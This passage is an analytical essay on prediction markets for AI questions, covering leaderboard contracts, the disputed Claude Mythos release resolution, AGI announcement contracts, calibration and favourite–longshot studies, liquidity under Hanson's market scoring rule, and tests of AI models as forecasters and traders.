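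Schwarz accepts that better AI markets may appear, but his own evidence from the pandemic suggests that good questions are not enough. When Kalshi launched in July 2021, it offered the kind of market experts had asked for, with weekly questions on vaccinations and case numbers. These drew an average of $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000, which they then did. As far as Schwarz can tell, no hospital system or public agency ever adopted the odds. An exchange that replaced its AI leaderboard contracts with more useful ones might lose its bettors without attracting any readers.

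### What a leaderboard contract leaves out

An insurer choosing an AI model to read claims needs to know how often each model misreads documents like the insurer's, what the model costs and whether customers' data will stay private. A contract on which model will rank first at Arena doesn't cover any of these questions.

Arena's votes measure which answer visitors prefer, which is only loosely related to capability. Most people can tell which of two emails reads better, but few will check a long proof or run a large program before they vote. Kalshi also uses the ranking without style control, so presentation alone can raise a model's score. Schwarz makes the stronger claim that AI experts do not consider Arena a credible measure. His argument holds without it, because even a fair vote on which answer people prefer would not give the insurer the information it needs.

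Betting on which model ranks first also discards most of the information in the votes. By Arena's formula, a model with a five-point lead wins 50.7% of its decided votes against the runner-up, while a model with a 100-point lead wins 64%. The contract pays one dollar in both cases, so its result doesn't help someone choosing an AI model tell a gap they could safely ignore from one that might matter to them.

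A weekly deadline makes these markets even less useful to decision makers. The current ranking is public, and the leader usually keeps its place for another week, so most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether a rival will release a model and collect enough votes in time. That timing matters a great deal to someone holding the contract, but a firm that will use its chosen model for a year has little reason to care whether a competitor launches on a Friday or the following Tuesday.

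The exchanges do have a good reason to use Arena, because they need a figure that outsiders publish on a known date, so that nobody at the exchange has to decide which model is best. Kalshi's LiveBench contracts avoid the objection to voting but still pay only for first place. Other contracts combine several questions in one. Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Mythos* (2026) gives the rules for a contract on the model's first score in Arena's coding table. The contract pays No if the score is too low or if no qualifying model comes out by the end of the year. A low price could therefore mean that traders expect a weak model or no model at all.

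### The Claude Mythos contract

Even a contract on a simple event, such as a release, can leave out what a reader wants to know. The disputed contract on Claude Mythos opened on 27 March 2026, the day after the leak that prompted it. This timing fits Schwarz's observation that markets can follow a risk but rarely detect one, because a story must already be large to attract enough traders.

The original rules in Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Mythos released by* (2026) required a model named "Claude Mythos" or one "confirmed to be the same model referenced in the leak". Either Anthropic or a consensus of credible reporting could confirm this. The model also had to be open to the general public.

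On 9 June, Anthropic launched two models that each clearly met only one of these conditions. Mythos 5 had the right name, but only a restricted group of organisations could use it, while Claude Fable 5 was open to the public under a different name. Anyone who had bet on Yes therefore needed Fable 5 to count as the leaked model. That view had some support from a report, quoted in a play-money question displayed by Mantic, that Fable 5 was "likely the public-facing version of Claude Mythos 5".

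Polymarket settled the matter with a clarification that accepted any model that Anthropic "officially describes as a “Mythos-class” model or similar". This English wording comes from a related contract on the exact release date, recorded by Polymarket Explorer, and it matches the text Fanpage.it published in Italian. Under the original rules, the outcome depended on whether the public could use one particular model. After the clarification, any model in the class was enough, and Anthropic could describe any number of models as belonging to it.

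Bettors objected that Fable was much more limited than the leaked model, but the contract on a release by 9 June still resolved Yes, according to Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026* (2026). That contract had a volume of $1.21 million, and the contracts with later deadlines also went to 100%.

Polymarket's reading is defensible if the question was when the public would get a model of the Mythos generation. But the leak mattered largely because Mythos could reportedly find and exploit software flaws better than human experts, and Anthropic had limited access to about 150 organisations for that reason. A bank's security team would have wanted to know when anyone could use those abilities. If the bettors were right about Fable's limits, the team could not have learned that from the Yes resolution. In August, Kalshi's traders still thought Anthropic was unlikely to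 release Mythos to the public before 2027, although Polymarket had paid out on its release two months earlier.

The ambiguity also affected the odds before anyone had heard of Fable. On 25 April, the contract for a release by 30 June stood at 32 cents, according to Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 30, 2026* (2026), with only about $8,500 of orders on display. Suppose traders saw a 20% chance that Mythos itself would come out in time, a 30% chance that only a limited relative would, and a 40% chance that Polymarket would count the relative. The fair price would be:

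0.20 + (0.30 × 0.40) = 0.32

A trader who saw a 32% chance of Mythos itself and no chance of a related model would pay the same price. The price therefore combined a forecast about Anthropic with a forecast about how Polymarket would interpret its own rules, and observers could not separate the two.

Such clarifications are common enough to have become controversial. Mint's *How a student’s surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero* describes a student who lost $35,000 in June betting on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. Strategy had sold some, but it disclosed the sale on 1 June, and Polymarket added a note that this was too late. Critics say this amounts to changing a bet after people have paid for it. Polymarket replies that clarifications keep results consistent with a contract's stated terms and intended meaning.

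When bettors still disagree, holders of UMA tokens vote, and Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* reports that many of them also bet. A Wall Street Journal analysis linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts, and in nearly one in five disputes at least one voter had money on the outcome. Polymarket says that only 0.2% of its contracts go to a vote, but the share may be higher for AI contracts, because rules written months earlier are likely to miss a new kind of AI release.

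Polymarket learned from the episode and used the clearer phrase "Mythos-class" from the start in its next contract. But Polymarket Explorer shows only 28 traders and about $1,000 in volume for that contract.

### The questions that nobody trades

Scott Alexander has a related complaint that better wording would not fix. He had once predicted that large prediction markets would revolutionise society, but in January 2026 he wrote in Astral Codex Ten that they now existed and he did not feel revolutionised. One possible explanation he gives is that the exchanges have the wrong questions; he does not blame inaccurate odds. He lists some questions that important disagreements depend on: whether scaling (training ever larger models with ever more computing power) will lead all the way to AGI, whether AI will be misaligned and pursue aims its developers did not intend, and whether selling American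 chips to China will help it win the AI race.

Some of these questions now have contracts with similar titles, such as Kalshi's on whether OpenAI will achieve AGI before 2030. But OpenAI could get there with a new method after scaling had failed, or scaling could succeed first at another company, so neither a Yes nor a No would settle Alexander's question. The question about chips requires comparing what happens if the sales go ahead with what happens if they don't, and only one of these can be observed. It is even harder to write a contract on misalignment, because a model could pass every test and still have aims that nobody has found, and people disagree about what evidence would count.

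One reply is to let users write the questions, which Alexander suggests for real-money platforms. An exchange's staff would then no longer decide which subjects to cover. According to Schwarz, only Manifold currently allows user-written questions, and it uses play money. But users are drawn to the same subjects as everyone else. The question on Mantic was whether Claude Fable would come out by 17 June, and two of the bets on it were for 4 and 25 points. User-created markets would make it easier to ask about misalignment, but they would not make the answer easier to settle or give anyone a reason to bet much on it.

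Another reply is to replace a broad question with a bundle of narrow ones. Nobody can settle whether scaling will be enough for AGI, but traders could bet on whether next year's largest model will pass a certain test. If scaling is enough, suppose the chance of a pass is *a*, and if it is not, suppose the chance is *b*. The price of the narrow contract then implies a probability for the broad claim:

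P(scaling is enough) = (price − b) / (a − b)

If the model has an 80% chance of passing when scaling is enough (*a*) and a 40% chance when it is not (*b*), a contract price of 70 cents implies a 75% chance that scaling is enough. Someone who puts *b* at 60% would infer a 50% chance from the same price. The price alone doesn't give *a* or *b*, so readers have to estimate them, and disagreements about scaling are largely disagreements about these two numbers.

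A bundle is still useful if people state their values of *a* and *b* before the results arrive, because each result should then change their view of the broad question by an amount they have already accepted. Several narrow questions also give more evidence than one, as long as they don't all depend on the same event. But a bundle works best for people who have already thought hard about the broad question, and it can't give a policymaker a ready-made probability that AI will be misaligned.

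### Forecasting platforms and expert panels

A forecasting platform does not need a bettor on each side, so it can cover questions that would attract little trade. Schwarz says that Metaculus has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts on risks, health and technology over more than ten years, but that they have had minimal effect on institutions. This counts against the idea that better questions alone would bring in decision makers. Schwarz is well placed to know, as a former Metaculus executive, but he does not list the institutions that ignored the forecasts.

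He could not establish whether Metaculus is more accurate than the exchanges. Too few of its questions overlapped with theirs, and a site can get a better Brier score just by asking easier questions. He concludes that the operators of large real-money markets have not shown that their markets beat earlier methods, though they may.

Expert panels are another option. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly asks specialists for forecasts about AI. A panel can take on questions that will not resolve for decades, and its members can explain their answers. But they lose no money when they are wrong, and whoever picks the panel influences the result. A panel and a market can be compared directly only when they answer the same question. This happened in August with the LiveBench coding contract, when Kalshi's traders were much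 more confident in Anthropic than the eight experts were. The choice of source can therefore matter a great deal, but one result is not enough to establish which source is generally better.

### AI forecasters

Schwarz expects AI systems to replace both. The most direct test against market prices is Prophet Arena, which uses contracts on Kalshi. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) used it to evaluate 23 models on 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025. A search tool collected news about each event. Every model received the same material, along with Kalshi's latest prices and volumes, and gave a probability for each contract. The researchers left out forecasts from the last three hours before a result, when having the latest news matters more than reasoning.

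| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Return on $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.943 |
| Kalshi prices | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.899 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | $0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.805 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The last column gives the average amount a bettor would have got back from a $1 bet on whichever side looked like better value according to the forecast. Even with GPT-5's forecasts, the bettor would have lost almost six cents on average.

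GPT-5 was tested against the market on the same questions, but its input included the market price. A model that copied the price would have tied with the market, so a near-tie shows much less skill than it would if GPT-5 had worked from the news alone. In a smaller experiment on 100 events, the models did best with both news and prices and worst with neither. This suggests that AI forecasters may partly depend on the markets they are supposed to replace.

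GPT-5's lead of 0.003 is also too small to mean much. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) measure a forecaster's edge as the market's Brier score minus the forecaster's. If the market price implies a 60% chance, the forecaster predicts 80% and the event happens, the edge is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. They calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a true average edge of 0.02 requires about 350 resolved questions, and that an edge of 0.01 requires about four times as many. By the same scaling, an edge of 0.003 would require more than 15,000 questions, or fewer if the forecaster stays close to the market price.

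Some models beat the market on forecasts made well in advance, though traders overtook them as the result approached. That is encouraging for decision makers, who usually need a forecast early. But 76% of the events were sporting events, so the test is weak evidence of how well the models would predict AI releases or laws.

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a harsher test because the models had to trade. Six models each received $10,000 to bet on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model could search the web, make notes and trade in 29 market series, which included AI model rankings. All six lost money, with losses ranging from 16.0% for GLM-4.7 to 30.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

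These losses are a good reason not to let such a model invest one's savings, but they do not show that its forecasts were worse than the market's. As Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out, profit also depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk. Trading also costs money because of the bid-ask spread, and Claude Opus 4.5 made 886 trades. On Polymarket, where the models could bet on any market on the exchange, the average loss over four weeks was only 1.1%, but one model made no trades there and another made 18.

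Zhang and colleagues also tested four newer models for three days in March with simulated money. On Polymarket, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.02% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.06%. The researchers say three days is too short to support any conclusion. Neither test included models from the generation that led the rankings in late 2026, so the results probably understate what AI forecasters can do now.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite older results comparing AI models with people, from ForecastBench, a test in which both answer the same questions. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, had a Brier score of 0.096, and the general public had about 0.121. The best models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast and 0.136 when they could not. The superforecasters' score does not show that they are better than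 markets, which scored 0.187 in Prophet Arena, because the ForecastBench questions were different and may have been much easier.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute extrapolated that AI would overtake the best human forecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Prediction Arena's results can't confirm this because no group of human traders worked with the same money and rules.

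Schwarz prefers AI partly for reasons other than accuracy. He expects people who ask Claude about a subject they care about to prefer its answer to Polymarket's odds "even if it is less accurate", because they can ask for the history, the reasons and what to do next. Claude can also discuss questions that no contract could settle, including most of those on Alexander's list. This helps people who are trying to understand a decision. But nobody can score Claude's probability that AI is misaligned unless someone can say what would settle the question, and a good record on sport and elections would be weak evidence that the number deserves trust.

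## How accurate the odds are, and what liquidity adds

Kalshi and Polymarket have settled hundreds of thousands of contracts, so researchers can check how often events at each price actually happened. Events with higher prices generally happen more often, but how accurate the prices are depends on the subject and on how far away the result is. Heavy trading improves accuracy less reliably than supporters expected. Very little of this evidence is about AI, because most of the trades are on sport, elections and cryptocurrency prices.

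### How the error varies by subject and date

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades in about 429,000 contracts on the two exchanges, up to the end of 2025. The method compares the price p in a group of trades with P, the chance that the event happened, using a line fitted to the logarithms of the odds:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + s × ln(p / (1 − p))

If a is 0 and the slope s is 1, the prices are perfectly calibrated. With a slope above 1, prices were too close to 50%, so that favourites won more often than their prices implied and outsiders less often. With a slope below 1, prices were too extreme. These are some of the slopes for Kalshi:

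| Subject | Last hour | 12–24 hours before | 2 days to 1 week before | Over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sport | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

Political prices were too cautious at almost every stage. If a is 0, a slope of 1.83 means that a political contract at 70 cents a few days before the result had about an 83% chance of paying:

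0.70^1.83 / (0.70^1.83 + 0.30^1.83) ≈ 0.83

Polymarket's political prices had the same fault, with an average slope of 1.45, so Kalshi's rules are probably not the cause. Le suggests that committed traders on both sides may stop the price from moving far enough. Weather prices had the opposite fault in the final hours, perhaps because traders overreact to storm forecasts.

The political odds were poorly calibrated but still informative. The average gap between price and frequency was 11.7 percentage points for politics and 0.8 for sport, yet politics had the better Brier score (0.119 against 0.185) because its prices differed much more between events that happened and events that did not. A reader who knows that political odds are too cautious can correct them, but correcting the odds on an evenly matched football game would not make the result easier to predict.

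Trade size mattered in politics too. On Kalshi, larger trades were made at less accurate prices. The slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. By the formula, again taking a as 0, a 70-cent price corresponded to a chance of about 73% in the small trades and about 81% in the large ones. On Polymarket the difference was smaller, and could be due to chance once Le accounted for many trades coming from the same market.

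None of the six subjects is technology. On Polymarket, technology launches went into a group called "Other", which made up 42.5% of the contracts, and Le left that group out of the comparison. The results for the other subjects are not a safe guide to technology. In Le's test, the pattern in five subjects poorly predicted the slopes in the sixth, and about half of the variation among the slopes appears to be noise.

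In August 2026 the odds that Claude would be the best AI at the end of the year were 66%. The corrected figure would be 76% if AI contracts behaved like political ones more than a month before the result, but would stay at about 66% if they behaved like entertainment contracts. Nobody has shown which comparison is right, and a leaderboard that depends on popular votes and surprise releases resembles both in some ways.

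### Why cheap contracts are usually too expensive

A slope above 1 implies that contracts on unlikely outcomes are overpriced. Economists call this the favourite–longshot bias and first found it in horse racing. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, looked for it in 46,282 Kalshi contracts that closed between 2021 and April 2025. They used each contract's last price and, where available, its price at 24-hour intervals for up to ten days before that. They left out contracts with less than $1,000 of trading.

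Their example shows how a small error in probability becomes a large loss. Suppose a contract costs 5 cents but the event happens only 3% of the time. Someone who buys 100 such contracts, each on a different event, pays $5 and gets back $3 on average, a loss of 40%. The people on the other side pay $95 and get back $97, a gain of 2.1%. In the actual data, buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money after fees, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit.

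Betting against unlikely outcomes earns little, which helps explain why traders do not remove the error. A trader has to put up $95 to make $2 on average, and one surprise wipes out the profit from 19 correct bets. If the result is far away, the money could also earn interest elsewhere. Bürgi and colleagues show that modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overestimate small chances are together enough to produce losses of the size they found.

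People who accepted an existing offer lost 31% on the average contract, while people who posted an offer and waited lost 10%. These averages count every contract equally, however much it cost, and two-thirds of the prices were very low or very high. Before fees, bettors' total winnings equalled other bettors' total losses.

Bürgi and colleagues see some evidence that the bias weakened in early 2025, but it did not weaken for the cheapest contracts. By their fitted equations, a Yes contract at 5 cents lost about 1.6 cents on average in 2024 and 1.7 cents in 2025. What changed was mostly how much the favourites gained.

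Traders also seem to prefer betting that something will happen. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett (2026) analyzed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that people bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly settle No. Many AI contracts are like this, since at most one company can win a market on the best AI, and a series of release deadlines usually starts with several dates that nobody will meet. The 86% odds on "Claude 5" in February fit the pattern, though a single contract can't confirm it.

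The closest look at technology markets is in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026), which covers 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Technology was one of seven categories. Buyers had spent about $260 million on technology contracts, or 1.1% of the total, and 3,656 of these markets had settled.

In the average technology market, purchases below 10 cents lost 20.7% (95% confidence interval 5.6% to 35.7%), while purchases at 90 cents or more gained 0.8%. When the researchers pooled all the money instead of averaging the markets, the loss on contracts below 10 cents was similar, at 18.9%, but the interval included zero. A 20% loss on 5-cent contracts means the events happened 4% of the time rather than 5%. That one-point error matters to someone who regularly buys these contracts, but not to someone who only wants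 to know whether a technology event is likely.

The result across all categories also depends on how the contracts are weighted. Cheap contracts lost 6.3% when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe gave each contract equal weight. When they grouped related contracts, so that an election with a dozen candidates counted once instead of twelve times, cheap contracts gained 4.1%. The bias was strongest in events with many contracts. Polymarket's monthly AI rankings have a contract for each company, so they may well have more of the bias than a simple contract on whether a model will be released.

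### Whether more trading means better odds

Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, says his company's goal is "liquidity and accuracy", which suggests that liquidity improves accuracy. Dan Schwarz tested whether it does for Asterisk, using the 6,797 markets he considered potentially useful, of which 5,703 had settled. He took the price 7, 30 and 90 days before each market settled and compared it with the result, using the Brier score and a measure of calibration.

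On both exchanges, higher volume was associated with greater accuracy only among markets that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample. In shorter markets, the relationship was not statistically significant. Volume may not matter there, or its effect may have been too small to detect in this sample. Accuracy in the useful markets improved until early 2025 and has not improved since.

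Schwarz offers two explanations for the short markets. The busiest ones may be on entertaining subjects that attract poorly informed bettors first and experts only later. Or a large volume may come from a few people betting thousands of dollars each, so there is no crowd whose knowledge the price could combine. The second explanation would be easy to test on Polymarket, where each account's trades are public, but Schwarz does not report doing so.

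Two science markets described in Scientific American fit the first explanation. After a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance of a declared pandemic that year at 19%. An infectious-disease researcher called the chance "very, very low". By the start of June, the odds had fallen to 5% and people had traded about $14 million in shares. Traders were close to a specialist's estimate on whether 2026 would be the hottest year on record. The odds were 34% on Polymarket and 32% on Kalshi, and the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather projected 28%. Amateurs can check their guesses against public temperature records, which are updated every month, but they can hardly check guesses about an outbreak in its early days.

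The weak relationship may also come from how Schwarz measured volume. If he used each market's total volume, he included trades made after he recorded the price. Suppose a contract sits at 5% for months, and then the event unexpectedly looks likely. Trading surges, and the early price turns out to have been badly wrong. Such surprises would make high-volume markets look inaccurate even if liquidity had helped. Counting only the money traded before he recorded each price would avoid the problem.

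His filtering could hide other patterns. The categories he removed at the start contain thousands of nearly identical questions, such as tomorrow's highest temperature in a city, which would offer the cleanest comparison between busy and quiet markets. He also adjusted his criteria for sorting the rest until he was satisfied with how they sorted the markets. The remaining questions cover different subjects, so a question about tariffs may be both busier and harder to predict than one about measles. However, he reports that the result for long markets also held among the markets he had judged useless, so the filter cannot have created that result.

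The finding that accuracy stopped improving also calls for caution. Schwarz dates markets by when they opened, and his data end in March 2026. Markets that opened in late 2025 count towards the accuracy figures only if they had settled by then, so the latest group lacks long-running markets, where he found that higher trading volume improved accuracy. The questions may also have become harder, since many in 2025 were about President Trump's changing policies. Traders might therefore have improved even though their scores did not.

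Other researchers have found that more trading improves accuracy when volume is very low. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares the exchanges with poll-based models in the 2024 US elections. Kalshi's and Polymarket's odds had better Brier scores than the models in every state compared, but Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days and drew little money, were less accurate. Higher volume did not always make the odds more accurate than poll-based forecasts, either. On which party would control the House, a trader who bet on the forecast from the polling site FiveThirtyEight would have made 32 cents per dollar staked at Kalshi's prices.

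Above that bottom range, extra volume does not seem to correct the overpricing of unlikely outcomes. Bürgi and colleagues divided their contracts into five groups by volume and found that the bias was strongest in the least traded fifth but differed little among the others. On Polymarket, buyers of cheap contracts lost 4% in the quarter of the sample with the least previous trading and 29% in the quarter with the most, according to Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe. These results are compatible with the finding that busy long markets have better Brier scores, because prices can distinguish likely events from unlikely ones even when a contract worth 3 cents sells for 5.

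### What liquidity does to a price

Volume is a record of past trading, while liquidity is how much someone can trade now before the price moves. The logarithmic market scoring rule, a design by Robin Hanson, makes the effect of liquidity exact. Traders in such a market buy from an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price, so nobody has to wait for a partner. If the market maker has sold y Yes contracts and n No contracts, traders have paid it according to the cost function:

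C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

A purchase costs the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price of one more Yes contract is the rate at which C rises with y:

price of Yes = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

The operator chooses b, which sets the liquidity. Before anyone has traded, y and n are both 0, so the price is 50% and C is b ln 2. For the price to reach 90%, e^(y/b) must be 9, which means that a trader has to buy b ln 9 Yes contracts. C is then b ln 10, and the cost of the whole move is:

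b ln 10 − b ln 2 = b ln 5 ≈ 1.609b

Moving the price from 50% to 90% costs about $161 if b is 100 and $16,094 if b is 10,000. A single $100 bet would move the price from 50% to 82% in the first market, but only to 50.5% in the second. One person's whim can therefore determine the odds when b is small.

Liquidity also increases the reward for being right. Suppose the true chance is 90% and one trader knows it. With b at 100, she buys about 220 contracts for $161 and expects to get back $198. Her $37 profit would not cover an afternoon of research into whether a laboratory is about to release a model. With b at 10,000, she would expect to make about $3,700, which might pay for a week of that research.

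In Hanson's design, the operator pays for liquidity by risking a loss of up to b ln 2, which is $69 in the small market and $6,931 in the large one. The loss is in effect a subsidy for information, but it is wasted if no trader has any. The price would then stay near its starting point, and an observer could wrongly assume that many traders had checked it. Liquidity can also delay a correction, because a well-informed trader with only $100 can barely move the price in the large market.

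Kalshi and Polymarket use order books instead, where the depth of the waiting offers, rather than b, determines how far a bet moves the price. Bürgi and colleagues give the example of a Kalshi contract in May 2025 on whether US prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April. A buyer could spend $33.60 at 32 cents and then another $3,336 at 33 cents. A $30 bet would not have changed the best price, while moving it past 33 cents would have taken nearly $3,400.

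Unlike b, this depth can disappear when news breaks, because the people who post offers can withdraw them. Leaving old offers up lets traders who read the news first profit at their expense. The odds may therefore be easiest to move when the most people are looking at them. High trading volume doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't measure how many offers remain.

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) explain in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* that an order book also weakens the link between profit and accuracy. Kagan works for Kalshi's research arm. In one of the paper's examples, the price is 50%, the true chance is 60%, and a trader believes it is 90%. His forecast is much further from the truth than the market's, yet he would make an average of 10 cents on each contract he buys at 50. Under Hanson's rule, he would act on his belief by pushing the price to 90% and, with b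 at 100, would lose $29 on average. On an order book, he can make a small bet, take the profit and never learn that his forecast was poor. The winnings of successful AI bettors are therefore weaker evidence of good forecasting than they seem.

### The record on AI questions

The large studies of Kalshi and Polymarket do not report AI contracts separately, and the nearest category, technology on Polymarket, covers much more than AI. The play-money site Manifold does label its AI questions, and *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives scores for them. The author compared each topic's Brier score with the score of a forecaster who always gives the share of that topic's questions that resolved Yes:

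skill = 1 − Brier score / (share × (1 − share))

A skill of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than quoting the average.

| Manifold topic | Questions | Skill 3 days after opening | Skill at the midpoint | Skill 3 days before the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
| AI | 4,215 | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| AI safety | 464 | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |
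| Competition mathematics | 359 | 0.089 | 0.185 | 0.412 |
| US politics | 6,146 | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |
| Sport | 3,412 | 0.169 | 0.287 | 0.517 |

About 32% of the AI questions resolved Yes, so always forecasting 32% would have scored 0.217. The actual odds were only a little better soon after opening, scoring about 0.181, but improved to 0.079 three days before the result. On these figures, AI was roughly as predictable as sport at first and more predictable near the end.

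These numbers deserve little weight, because the author hid the post after a reader found a flaw in it. The author had excluded questions that lasted less than a week or drew fewer than three traders, which nobody could have known when a question opened. This filter might explain one of the post's main findings, that early odds on Manifold were about eight percentage points too high. If a model came out four days after someone opened a question about its release, the question resolved Yes and the filter removed it, which left too many questions that resolved No.

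The late scores in the last column also make today's odds look more accurate than they are. A contract on a release settles Yes on the day of the launch, so "three days before the result" means three days before a launch whose date nobody knew in advance, when there are often leaks. A reader who sees a price today does not know whether the result is three days or three months away. Schwarz also counted his snapshots back from settlement, so they have the same weakness for any contract that can settle early.

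For real money, one can set some prices that news reports and market trackers happened to record beside the later results:

| Contract | When recorded | Odds | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok best AI at the end of 2025 | March 2025 | 35% | No | 0.12 |
| Anthropic best AI at the end of June 2026 | March 2026 | 57% | Yes | 0.18 |
| "Claude 5" released by 31 March 2026 | February 2026 | 86% | No | 0.74 |
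| Claude Mythos released by 30 June 2026 | 25 April 2026 | 32% | Yes | 0.46 |
| "Claude 5" released by 31 May 2026 | mid-May 2026 | 6% | No | 0.00 |

The average score is 0.30, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Without the March contract on "Claude 5", it would be 0.19, which looks respectable. Adding a few of the month-end contracts that traded at 97% shortly before the leader won would make the record look excellent, so the choice of contracts can determine how accurate the markets appear.

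Even an honest choice of examples can mislead. The 86% odds are in the table because people write about striking failures, but not about the hundreds of AI contracts that gradually fell to zero. A list of famous achievements, such as the gold-medal scores that AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind earned at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, would be slanted the other way. Everything on it would have happened, so any earlier odds below 100% would look too low, even if traders had been perfectly calibrated across all proposed milestones.

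The dates in the table are also uneven, ranging from about two weeks to nine months before the deadline, and four of the five contracts concern the same company. The result for Mythos depended on Polymarket's decision to count a related model. A much longer list would still need independent results. A researcher would need nearly 700 contracts priced at 70% to have an 80% chance of noticing that they really paid out 65% of the time. The monthly contest for the best AI yields only twelve results a year, and the contracts for different companies within one month all depend on the same leaderboard.

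A proper test would take every AI contract an exchange listed, record its price at fixed times after it opened, and treat related contracts as one event. It would also compare the prices with a simple baseline. In the two-monthly results from August 2025 to October 2026, the leading company kept first place in five cases out of seven. Someone who knew nothing about AI and always gave the current leader a 71% chance would have been perfectly calibrated over that period. The hard cases were the two changes of leader, when Anthropic overtook Google between December and February and when Google returned to first place between August and October. If the odds moved only after the new models had appeared on the leaderboard, traders were just repeating a ranking that anyone can read for free on Arena's site.

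## Whether markets can price AGI or catastrophe years ahead

A trader who spots a mistake in a market on which AI model will lead a leaderboard next month collects within weeks, but one who spots a mistake in an AGI market could wait years. The AGI payout would also depend on a definition simple enough for an exchange to apply, and money might matter much less by the time it arrives. Any of these three problems can make the price differ from what traders believe, so the odds on AGI need more interpretation than the odds on next month's leader.

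### What the AGI contracts pay on

Kalshi has two series of deadline contracts on AGI, and both settle on a company's own announcement. Contracts in the first series pay if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI (Solflare, *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*). Contracts in the second pay if "any company (public or private)" explicitly states by the deadline that it has achieved AGI, and calling a system "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" is not enough (Solflare, *When will any company achieve AGI?*). Polymarket's contract requires an announcement from OpenAI by the end of 2026, but the exchange will also consider a consensus of credible reporting, according to Struct.

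Manifold's *AGI When?* market is about ability, and resolves to the year in which some AI system could pass a demanding Turing test, where judges hold typed conversations with people and machines and try to tell them apart. The forecasting platform Metaculus asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system, and sets its own criteria for what counts.

| Platform | What settles the question | Odds | When | Trading |
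|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 | April 2026 | About $507,000 by January 2026 |
| Kalshi | Any company announces AGI | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 | June 2026 | – |
| Polymarket | OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | 11% to 15% | About the end of 2025 | $78,000 by June 2026 |
| Manifold | An AI could pass a long, adversarial Turing test | Mean year 2046 | About May 2026 | 1.1 million mana |
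| Metaculus | Someone announces a general AI system that meets the site's criteria | Median about 2033 | Early 2026 | None |

The Polymarket figure comes from the technology news site The Information, which gave one range for Polymarket and Kalshi together. By June, Polymarket's contract had 504 traders and only $9,139 of liquidity, so a modest bet could have moved its odds. None of the odds in the table reflects the models released in autumn 2026.

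Kalshi's two prices for a deadline at the end of 2029, 44% and 71%, were taken two months apart and are consistent, because the second contract also counts claims by other companies. The rule appears to require only a statement, without proof, so the odds are forecasts of what companies will say. A start-up with a weak system could settle the contract, while a company that built something most researchers would call AGI might avoid the word for legal or political reasons.

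Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that rules of this kind probably lead markets to forecast earlier dates. A platform needs a target that somebody can check, and such a target is narrower than most people's idea of AGI, so AI should reach it sooner. Their report for RAND, an American policy research organisation, was an experiment in which AI models wrote most of the first draft and researchers directed, checked and revised it.

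The dates it collects fit the argument. The Metaculus date is about 2033, while a survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. The same survey gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, so the choice of definition matters a great deal. But the survey dates from 2023, and its 2047 median was 13 years earlier than the median in a similar survey from 2022. If the researchers had answered again in 2026, much of the 14-year gap with Metaculus might have disappeared without any change of definition.

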